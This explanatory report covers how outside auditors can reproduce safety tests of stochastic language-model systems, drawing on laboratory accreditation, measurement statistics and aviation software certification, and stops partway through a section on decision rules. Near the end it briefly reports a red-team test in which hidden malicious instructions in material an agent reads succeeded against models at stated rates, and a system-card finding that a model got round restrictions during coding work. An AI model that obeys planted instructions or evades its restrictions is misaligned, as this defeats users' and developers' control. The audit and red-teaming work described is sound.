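# Reproducibility Standards for Third-Party Audits of Stochastic AI Systems

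## What it means to reproduce an audit when outputs vary

In a third-party audit of an AI system, someone outside the company that built the system checks whether a claim the company makes about it is true. Many of these are safety claims, about what the system will not do or will do only rarely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for making these checks routine for the most capable systems, much as outside accountants check the books of public companies. The practice is young, and Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous audit, even though auditors increasingly have to act as independent checks on the leading developers (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

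Audits of systems built on language models are hard to reproduce partly because these systems are stochastic, meaning that chance affects their outputs. An auditor who sends an assistant the same dangerous request twice may get a refusal the first time and full instructions the second. A single test run therefore neither proves nor refutes a claim about what the system does, and a second auditor who repeats the run and gets different outputs has not necessarily found an error in the first audit. Anyone who wants to check an audit has to decide which parts of it should be the same when it is repeated.

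### How a language model chooses its words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again, with the longer text as input.

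Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. The model gives them scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of token *i* is then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score, the sum runs over all the candidates, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice. The same four scores give quite different odds at different temperatures:

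| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly across the possible tokens. Going from 1 to 2 raises the chance of a denial from about 2% to about 8%, and auditors are usually looking for such unlikely outputs. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so most software always picks the top-scoring token at that setting.

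At any other temperature, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number in that range. At temperature 1, the look-up token occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.637, escalation from there to 0.839, clarification from there to 0.981, and denial the rest. A draw of 0.90 selects the request for clarification at temperature 1 but escalation at temperature 0.5.

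The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who uses the same seed, model, full input, settings and numerical details of the computation can reproduce a sampled output word for word.

External auditors seldom control everything that affects a system's output. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports a test in which a commercial provider received the same byte-identical request 50 times, with the seed fixed. The request was for a program that described a small simulated environment. The first three replies contained three different programs, and 18 of the 50 matched the environment exactly. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee consistent results either. *The Instability of Safety*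 (Larsen, 2025) found that between 5 and 12% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, still changed verdict across repeated tries at temperature 0. Some of this variation probably came from the hardware's arithmetic and some from noise in the model that did the grading.

Agents, which use a language model to call tools and take actions, have further sources of variation. One different token can change a search query or a refund decision, and the rest of the attempt then takes a different path. Web pages and customer databases can also change between runs, even if the seed is fixed.

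### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement science faced this problem long before computing did, and it distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. For repeatability, JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats close together in time. JCGM's *measurement reproducibility* defines reproducibility as precision under conditions that include different locations, operators and measuring systems. The different systems may use different procedures, and JCGM asks for a statement, as far as practical, of what changed and what stayed the same.

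Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, takes an illustration from a chemistry textbook. A student who does five titrations in quick succession, with the same glassware and solutions, learns how repeatable the method is. Five people who do one titration each, in different laboratories on different days, learn how reproducible it is. The two kinds of spread have a simple relation:

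s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation within one laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation due to differences between laboratories, and s_R is the total. If one auditor's repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points and differences between auditors contributed 0.4, the total across auditors would be 0.5. An auditor who reports only the variation among their own reruns therefore understates the uncertainty of the result. In this tradition reproducibility is a matter of degree, measured by how closely results from different laboratories agree.

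Computing developed its own definitions. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whom Plesser credits as one of the first to address the problem in computational work, used "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same data and getting the same results, which he thought a clerk could do. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, at first used "reproduced" to mean that a different team had obtained the result with its own materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated", so "reproduced" now means that a different team obtained the result with the original authors' materials. In AI policy, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) also uses the narrower computing sense of consistent results from the same data,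 code, methods and conditions.

The confusion causes practical problems, because a developer that calls its safety results reproducible may mean only that its own script prints the same table when run again. The older definitions are more useful for audits. Repeatability is agreement between results when the same team repeats the same test under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement when a different team, using different equipment, tests the same claim.

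### Same output, same rate, same conclusion

An auditor reproducing an earlier test still has to decide what must match. The goal could be the same output word for word, the same failure rate within a margin stated beforehand, or the same conclusion about the developer's claim.

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, makes nearly the same distinctions for experiments in general. He calls an experiment outcome reproducible if the outcome is the same, analysis reproducible if the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation, and interpretation reproducible if only the conclusion is the same. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), a replication study, used a version of this scheme to sort repeated experiments into identical, consistent and failed.

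Identical output is a poor target for most safety claims, because they concern how often a system fails over many requests, each with fresh random draws. Suppose a second auditor obtains the first auditor's seeds and equipment, reruns 300 prompts and gets the same 300 refusals word for word. This is good evidence that the first auditor kept an honest record, but it adds no information about the failure rate, because the second run repeats the same draws. Gundersen says that such a repeat, in which someone else has only pushed the button, has little if any value.

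A mismatch between outputs is also weak evidence that an audit failed to reproduce. Larsen tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of temperature and seed. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and compliance. Two evaluators who tried each prompt once, with different seeds, could therefore disagree about many individual prompts without either having made a mistake. Because the models were small, the exact figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

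A failure rate varies less between runs than the result on a single prompt, because chance differences tend to average out over many prompts. Two measured rates will still not match exactly, so the auditors need to decide in advance how large a gap between them would require an explanation.

Whether two auditors reach the same conclusion doesn't depend only on how close their measured failure rates are. If the claim is that a system fails less than 1% of the time, auditors who measure 0.1% and 0.5% may both support it, even though their results differ fivefold. Auditors who measure 0.9% and 1.1% have almost the same result, but they will reach opposite verdicts if they only compare their figures with the threshold. They can avoid this by using a decision rule, chosen before testing, that turns a measured result and its uncertainty into pass, fail or undecided. Under most sensible rules, both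 of these auditors would report "undecided" unless their samples were very large.

Gundersen cautions that repeating an experiment raises trust in its result, but new support for the underlying hypothesis requires a different experiment. A second auditor who reuses the first auditor's prompts is mostly checking the first auditor's work, and would test the claim itself by writing new prompts in the same harmful category.

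Reproducing the exact output is useful after an incident. If an agent has issued a refund it should have refused, or an assistant has given one user dangerous instructions, the investigator needs to understand that one event, and a failure rate doesn't explain it. An exact replay lets the investigator change one thing at a time, such as a retrieved document or a line of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and see which change makes the failure disappear. According to Hydari and Iqbal, this requires saving the text the model actually received, including retrieved material and memory, along with the list of tools, the tools' recorded replies, the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. A log of only the user's message and the final answer is far from enough. Plesser similarly argues for keeping code and inputs even when a rerun fails,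 because people can examine them to look for the cause.

### A disputed claim

In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its assistant complies with fewer than 1% of requests in a defined harmful category. Its evidence is one run (a complete pass through a set of test items) of 300 prompts, with one sample, or output, per prompt and 0 failures. An outside auditor samples each of the same 300 prompts ten times and sees 21 failures. Seven prompts produce three failures each, and the other 293 produce none.

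Nobody should have expected the auditor to reproduce the developer's exact outputs. The auditor saw failures where the developer saw none, but a prompt that fails three times in ten will usually pass a single try, so the developer may have honestly recorded no failures by chance. Whether the claim of "fewer than 1% of requests" holds depends partly on what is counted. The auditor's failures make up less than 1% of all outputs, but more than 2% of prompts failed at least once. Neither party has yet calculated the uncertainty in either figure.

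Real evaluations have the same problem. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared 5 samples per prompt with 150. For Gemma, an open model from Google, the share of unsafe responses stayed at 0.63%, while the number of prompts observed to fail rose from 84 to 290. A developer could cite the steady rate and a critic could cite the more than threefold rise in failing prompts, and both would be accurate. Tests with few samples per prompt tend to make models look safer than they are. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), three samples per prompt at temperature 0 produced no failures on a large majority of prompts for several models. However, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful responses at every temperature tested.

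The parties to such a dispute need different things from the evidence. The developer needs the 21 transcripts, with full inputs and outputs, so that it can fix the 7 weak spots or contest the grading. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors at fixed points in an audit and would keep their responses on file. The auditor needs enough access to take ten samples where the developer took one, and the freedom to choose that number. A regulator deciding whether the assistant may stay on the market needs the conclusion, the decision rule behind it, and some idea of how often that rule gives the wrong answer, but has little use for any single transcript.

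A second auditor, whose job is to check the first, might be a rival firm, a public body or an "auditor of auditors", which Brundage and colleagues propose on the model of the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Paskov and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, at least three parties may run evaluations of the same model: its provider, the EU's AI Office, and independent experts acting for that office. The second auditor needs a fuller record than anyone else. Brundage and colleagues ask for the procedures, the evidence, the criteria and the reasoning behind key judgements to be recorded in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the approach and verify the results.

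Developers rarely publish that much. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. It gives a common example, the claim that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark, which typically comes without the prompts or the instructions to the people who rated the answers. Sharing materials helps only if they are complete. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 research papers, 18 of which had both used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Five of the 18 packages were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. A second auditor who had only "0 of 300" and "21 of 3,000"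 would have even less to work with, and could not tell whether the developer and the first auditor had tested the same model version, at the same temperature, with the same definition of failure.

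## What laboratory testing and software certification require of evidence

People rely on tests they could not run themselves, such as measurements of lead in drinking water or checks on flight-control software. Laboratories and aviation regulators have spent decades working out when an outsider should believe such tests, and they reached different answers. A testing laboratory has to show that its staff and methods are competent and that its results agree with those of other laboratories, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to show how it built the software and that its tests reach every part of the code. An auditor of a language model can adopt most of the laboratory's rules, but much of the aviation approach depends on features that language models don't have.

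### What a testing laboratory has to show

ISO/IEC 17025, whose current edition dates from 2017, is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. It applies to laboratories that test concrete as well as those that test software security, so it lists what a laboratory must be able to show about any test it offers, rather than how to perform particular tests.

A laboratory that uses a published standard method has to verify that it can perform the method properly. If it wrote the method itself or modified a standard one, it has to validate the method, which means producing evidence that the method suits its intended use. For example, a laboratory with a new way of measuring lead in water might add a known amount of lead to clean water and check that the method measures that amount. It might then change the analyst or the room temperature to see whether the result changes,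 and compare its results with those from an older method.

For every test, the laboratory must keep technical records that would let someone repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original and help them identify what affected the result. Staff write down observations when they make them. If someone later corrects a figure, the laboratory keeps both the old and the new one, with the date and the person's name.

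The laboratory also has to evaluate its measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value plausibly lies. A report on a water sample might give 9 micrograms of lead per litre, plus or minus 1.5, at 95% confidence. If the legal limit is 10, the water may or may not comply, and the laboratory needs a decision rule for such cases. Where a test doesn't allow a rigorous calculation, ISO/IEC 17025 permits an estimate based on theory or practical experience.

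Traceability connects the laboratory's instruments to a common reference. The laboratory calibrates its balance with weights that a better-equipped laboratory has calibrated against its own, and the chain continues up to a national measurement institute. Each link adds some uncertainty, which the laboratory has to include in its total. If a quantity has no suitable international unit, a laboratory may use a reference material with a certified value or a method that the field has agreed on.

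Outsiders rely on accreditation to know that a laboratory does all this. An accreditation body sends technical assessors to examine the laboratory's records and watch its staff at work. It then accredits the laboratory for a listed scope of tests, not for its work in general. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026) lists the stages as application, preliminary assessment, initial assessment and award, followed by routine surveillance and renewal. Accreditation bodies also recognise one another's decisions, so a report from one country is accepted in another. According to TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals, Global Accreditation Cooperation has run that arrangement since January 2026, replacing two older organisations.

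A laboratory can have perfect paperwork and still get wrong answers, and proficiency testing exists to catch this. An organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories without telling them its value, and scores each reply:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the organiser has assigned to the material, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. If X is 20 and σ is 2, a laboratory that reports 27 has a z-score of 3.5. By convention, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a laboratory that scores 3 or more in either direction must find out what went wrong. Accredited laboratories must take part in such exercises, or in similar comparisons, where suitable ones exist.

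### How far apart two laboratories may be

ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, puts numbers on how closely laboratories should agree. It treats each result y as a sum:

y = m + B + e

The term m is the average that laboratories in general would obtain for the material. B is the amount by which one particular laboratory tends to read high or low, and e is random error, which changes with every repeat. As with the chemistry students, the repeatability variance s_r² (the variance of e) and the between-laboratory variance s_L² (the variance of B) add up to the reproducibility variance s_R². Two limits follow:

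r = 2.8 s_r and R = 2.8 s_R

About 95% of the time, two results from the same laboratory should differ by no more than the repeatability limit, r, and two results from different laboratories by no more than the reproducibility limit, R. Each limit is 2.8 times the corresponding standard deviation. The factor 2.8 is 1.96 multiplied by √2. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and the √2 accounts for the error in both results.

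Suppose two laboratories measure how often the same model complies with harmful requests, and that for this test s_r is 1 percentage point and s_L is 2 points. Then r is 2.8 points. The reproducibility standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 points, so R is about 6.3 points. If one laboratory reports a failure rate of 12% and the other reports 17%, the 5-point gap is within R. A gap at least that large would occur in about one comparison in nine even if both laboratories did everything right, so it is not grounds for accusing either of a mistake. If one laboratory had obtained both figures itself, the gap would be well beyond r. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 2,500, so the laboratory should look for something that changed between its two runs, such as the model version or the automated grader (the program or model that scores the outputs).

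Collecting more outputs would do little to reduce the disagreement between the two laboratories. At a failure rate near 15%, about 1,275 independent outputs give an s_r of 1 point. A hundred times as many would cut s_r to 0.1, but R would only fall from 6.3 points to 5.6, because most of the spread comes from differences between the laboratories. In an AI test, these could include the wording of the prompts, the grader, and the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). In this example, a laboratory that bases its margin of error only on its own sampling would report about plus or minus 2 points, but the margin for a single result is about plus or minus 4.4 points when differences between laboratories are included.

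A laboratory cannot estimate s_L from its own data alone. ISO 5725 uses a joint experiment, commonly with 8 to 15 laboratories, in which each tests the same material several times. If each laboratory ran the test twice and the variance of their averages was 4.5, random error would account for half of s_r², or 0.5. The remaining 4 would be the between-laboratory variance, giving the s_L of 2 points used above. With only ten laboratories, this estimate of s_L could easily be off by a quarter. The 2.8 multiplier also assumes roughly normal errors, so it is unreliable for failures so rare that a test may produce only a few or none.

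Laboratories can agree closely and still be wrong. ISO 5725 distinguishes precision, which is how closely results agree, from trueness, which is how close their average comes to an accepted reference value. If every auditor used the same faulty grader, the between-laboratory standard deviation (s_L) would shrink, but all of their results would be wrong by a similar amount.

### How aviation certifies software

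RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards, published DO-178C in 2011, and regulators in the United States and Europe accept it as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. The process starts from the harm that a failure could cause. Engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software went wrong, and the answer determines its level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence | What tests must cover in the code |
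|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions, and each condition's effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

An objective is something the manufacturer has to demonstrate, for example that the test procedures are correct. Independence means that someone checks the work other than the person who did it. The checker can be a colleague at the same company, so this is weaker independence than a third-party audit provides, although the aviation authority or its delegates also review the evidence.

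The manufacturer has to trace every requirement down to the code and the tests. A requirement might be that the thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, must never deploy in flight. Engineers break this down into more detailed requirements, write code for each one, and write tests from the requirements, not from the code. The code also has to trace back to the requirements, and if a reviewer finds code that no requirement explains, the manufacturer has to remove it or justify it.

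Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. Suppose the software allows the reversers to deploy only if the pilot has pulled the lever and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. One test in which deployment goes ahead is enough to execute the statement, and a second in which it doesn't covers both outcomes of the decision. Level A requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests out of the eight possible combinations do this:

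| Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first and second rows differ only in the lever, the first and third rows differ only in the weight, and the last two rows differ only in the spinning. If the requirements-based tests leave some code unexercised, the engineers have to find out whether they missed a test, missed a requirement, or left in code that serves no purpose.

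Configuration control links this evidence to the right product. The manufacturer identifies every version of the requirements, code and tests, controls changes to them, and archives what is needed to rebuild the exact program years later, including the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program). A tool may need qualification, or evidence that it is dependable, if it replaces a manual step and nobody checks its output. Qualification requires stronger evidence for a tool that could introduce an error into the flight software than for one that could only fail to detect an error.

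Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be about as rare as one in a billion flight hours, and no practical amount of testing could demonstrate that. DO-178C therefore relies on evidence about how the manufacturer built and checked the software. Level A requires the most thorough evidence, but it doesn't assign the software a failure rate or show that anyone has measured its reliability. Software can also meet its requirements and still be unsafe if the requirements are flawed. Investigators of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 found that a flight-control function had pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, as its design allowed.

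Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, combines elements of laboratory testing and software certification. The vendor writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats and in which configuration. A laboratory licensed by the national scheme examines and tests the product against that target, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The laboratories generally also need ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. ThePrint carried a company announcement that Acucert, in India, had received this accreditation.

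The vendor chooses one of seven evaluation assurance levels, or a set of requirements written for that type of product. At level 1 the evaluators mostly test the product's functions, at level 4 they also examine its design and some of its source code, and level 7 requires a formal mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that it is more secure. The certificate covers one version, and a vendor that makes a major change must have the product evaluated again.

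Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels that depend largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

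### What carries over to language models

The laboratory rule on records suits stochastic systems well because it requires similar conditions when a test is repeated, not an identical result. The records of an AI test must cover more, including the system prompt and tools, because a change to either can alter the result as much as a badly calibrated instrument can.

The requirement to state uncertainty also carries over to AI audits, although evaluators often leave some of it out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary practices, numbered AI 800-2, for testing language models on benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how the draft divides the variation in a score between the randomness of the outputs and the choice of test items. The draft also warns that the statistical analysis may not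 account for factors such as prompt format and the task environment. In ISO 5725 terms, those factors belong mostly to s_L, which was the larger part of the spread in the two-laboratory example.

The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. They found that an agent given the same task under identical conditions frequently succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers' combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. They used few benchmarks, and newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to infer consistency from a high score.

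Configuration control is at least as necessary for a language model as for an aircraft, because so many parts of the system affect its behaviour, but the developer, not the auditor, controls most of them. An auditor also has to decide which components to count as part of the system. NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a standard for AI testing gives the example of an organisation that checks the security of the model but not the infrastructure around it. Its findings would provide little evidence about the security of the whole system.

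Tool qualification clearly suits automated graders, which replace a human check and could miss a failure. Benchmark answer keys need the same scrutiny. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, marked some correct solutions as wrong, which made agents look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, the agents' scores for predicting their own success rose in almost every case.

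Requirements tracing mostly fails for AI models. A developer can specify that its assistant must refuse to help with a defined kind of cyberattack, but training spreads the behaviour over billions of numerical weights, so no one can identify the part that implements the requirement or show that every other part has a legitimate purpose. NIST notes that some objectives for AI systems can't even be turned into criteria precise enough to test. An auditor can still usefully link each safety claim to the test items that bear on it, but can't trace the claim to specific parts of the model.

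Structural coverage fails for a related reason. In many language models, nearly every weight takes part in processing every prompt, so a single test would reach almost complete coverage even if it revealed almost nothing. Testing every possible input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens. NIST adds that engineers generally can't formally verify how large models behave, and that methods for testing a system piece by piece are often hard to apply.

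The Princeton researchers suggest deliberately varying the test conditions instead, by rewording a request, reordering the fields in a data file, or making a tool fail. In their tests, agents often handled tool failures well but had trouble with harmless rewording. Such variation is a useful substitute, and laboratories do much the same when they validate a method. But unlike engineers, who can tell when they have covered every decision in a program, an auditor can't tell when the testing is complete, because a twenty-first rewording might produce a result that the first twenty didn't.

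An auditor can, however, check the ordinary code around the model much as an aviation engineer would. If the scaffold contains a rule that blocks refunds above $500, the auditor can trace that requirement to the code and test both sides of the limit. A safety claim that relies on such a rule is therefore easier to verify than one that relies on the model's own behavior.

Reference material is the hardest part of laboratory testing to replace in an AI audit. A water laboratory can buy a sample with a certified lead content, but no one can supply a language model whose true rate of harmful answers is known. An auditor could build a dummy system that fails at random in exactly 2% of its replies, and a correct testing process should then measure about 2%. That would check the sampling and counting, but not whether the auditor's prompts expose a real model's weaknesses. Expert-labelled transcripts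 can serve as a reference for graders, but the "true value" is only a consensus among people who may disagree.

Public measurement bodies have begun to work on AI testing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would grade models in selected areas on data that only the platform provides. A shared test makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't supply a true failure rate. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, has a new Centre for AI Measurement. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) describes its September 2026 call for evidence, meant to help decide which testing problems the centre should tackle first.

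Language models change faster than certification can follow. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Laboratories already do part of this by limiting each test report to the items tested. Aviation engineers can trace a change through the requirements to see which tests they need to repeat. After a developer retrains a model, however, any of its behaviours might have changed, and only new testing will show which.

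### Accrediting AI testers and writing test standards

Accreditation already works for some narrow kinds of AI. Biometric Update reported that BixeLab, a biometrics laboratory, had obtained US accreditation to test for bias between groups of people. Assessors could judge its competence partly because an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, describes how to do that test. Language models have no equivalent standard yet. Some accreditations with "AI" in the name don't cover AI testing. NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) announced ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for a Polish facility, but the accreditation covers security tests of internet-connected consumer devices.

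Singapore's AI Verify Foundation runs an accreditation programme for firms that test generative AI applications. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported the first five accreditations on October 14, 2026, for AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each accreditation lasts one year and covers particular kinds of testing. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors compare a firm's testing services with published guidelines and review its track record, finances and operations. A test by an accredited firm doesn't cover later changes to the AI system. The published criteria don't mention proficiency testing, so it is unclear whether two accredited firms would get similar results on the same system.

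Britain's moves cover companies and individual auditors as well as tests. UKAS, the national accreditation body, has accredited BSI, the British standards organisation, to certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how a company governs its AI work, and a well-run company can still release a model that fails its safety claims. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI launched schemes in October 2026 that include the performance of language models. These schemes are closer to product testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the government's plan for auditors, which starts with a code of ethics and a skills framework, with professional certification to follow.

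The missing test standard may come from ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would cover benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* announced the proposal in April 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* lists it as "AWI TS", an approved work item for a technical specification. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, and laboratories can't seek accreditation against this one until its text is settled.

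NIST is working on a broader standard for AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. NIST calls the document a "zero draft" because it plans to give the text to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, where it could still change a great deal. At the end of July 2026, a year after first asking for comments, NIST listed it as only an outline. The finished text is meant to be a general framework without detailed methods, so two auditors could both follow it and still choose different prompts, graders and numbers of samples.

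Two other NIST drafts from 2026 also emphasise adapting tests to the case. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals, which helps that organisation but makes its results harder to compare with anyone else's. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened for comment in November, covers measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

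The benchmark guidance in AI 800-2 comes closest to instructions that two auditors could both follow, but the draft treats the number of attempts per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent always fails the same few tasks, which a developer could fix, or fails different tasks each time.

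## Stating a claim that a test can refute

An auditor can't sensibly choose prompts, graders and sample counts until the developer's claim is precise enough for a test to refute. Many claims in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are too vague for that. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the model misbehaved more often than earlier ones in simulated use, but that "the absolute number remains low". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, put one kind of misbehaviour, getting round restrictions during coding work, at about 0.25% of tasks and thought that was rather a lot. OpenAI didn't define "low", so no measurement could settle the disagreement.

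### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim specifies the configuration (everything that defines the system under test, from the model version to the safeguards), the population of requests, what counts as a failure, how many attempts a user gets, a threshold and a confidence level. Two claims from September 2026 show how much of this information developers supply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model gave harmless responses to 99.53% (± 0.08%) of harmful requests on claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table lists what a reader can learn from the passage containing each claim.

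| Part | Anthropic: 99.53% harmless | OpenAI: "significantly safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Final model, near-final system prompt, reasoning on, production safeguards off | Model names only |
| Population | Single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Challenging requests from real use and red teaming |
| Failure | The response facilitates the requested harm | Missing |
| Attempts per user | Missing | Missing |
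| Threshold | Missing | Missing |
| Confidence level | "±" without an explanation | Missing |

Anthropic describes its configuration fairly fully, but an outsider can't recreate it on claude.ai, which uses the final system prompt and production safeguards. Such differences can change the result a great deal. Through the API, which lets programmers send requests straight to the model, the harmless rate with no system prompt was 94.67%, or about eleven times as many harmful responses.

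The definition of failure depends on how graders treat borderline cases. In one test, the model refused to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic, which grades conservatively, flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when the responses discouraged drug use. An auditor who regarded them as legitimate harm reduction would calculate a higher harmless rate from the same transcripts. The claim therefore needs a grading rubric with examples of borderline responses that pass and ones that fail.

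OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It warns that error rates on these benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but choosing prompts this way can also distort its comparison between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of all requests, but on different ones. If the test set contains only the old model's failures, the old model will fail almost every time and the new one about 5% of the time, although neither is safer.

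Neither claim accounts for users who try more than once. If each response had an independent 0.47% chance of being harmful, a user would have a 4.6% chance of getting at least one harmful response in ten attempts and a 38% chance in 100. Failures tend to cluster on particular prompts, so repeating a typical prompt would succeed less often, but a determined user can also reword the request. OpenAI does state the number of attempts for a test by Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools. Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read while working, and estimated the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

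Anthropic's "± 0.08%" is also ambiguous. It could be a 95% margin of error, which would imply about 28,000 independent outputs, or one standard error, which would imply only about 7,300. Anthropic refers readers to an earlier card for most of its method, and the passage with the result gives neither the number of prompts nor the number of samples per prompt.

The missing threshold is the most serious gap, because without one any result is compatible with the claim. With an invented threshold of 1%, a testable version of Anthropic's claim might read:

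> The final version of Claude Fable 5.1 facilitates the requested harm in fewer than 1% of first attempts at single requests from a named pool, as scored under a published rubric. The model runs on claude.ai with the launch system prompt, reasoning on and production safeguards off. The claim passes if the 95% upper confidence bound is below 1%.

The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the data at the stated confidence level. A result on a fixed set of prompts may not hold for the wider population of requests that users send.

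A developer that writes its own claim can make it easy to meet, for example by leaving out the languages in which its model performs worst. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria instead of being limited to those the developer chose.

### Decision rules and guard bands

Even with a threshold, the auditor needs a decision rule. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) describes the rules that testing laboratories use. ILAC was an international accreditation organisation, since replaced by Global Accreditation Cooperation.

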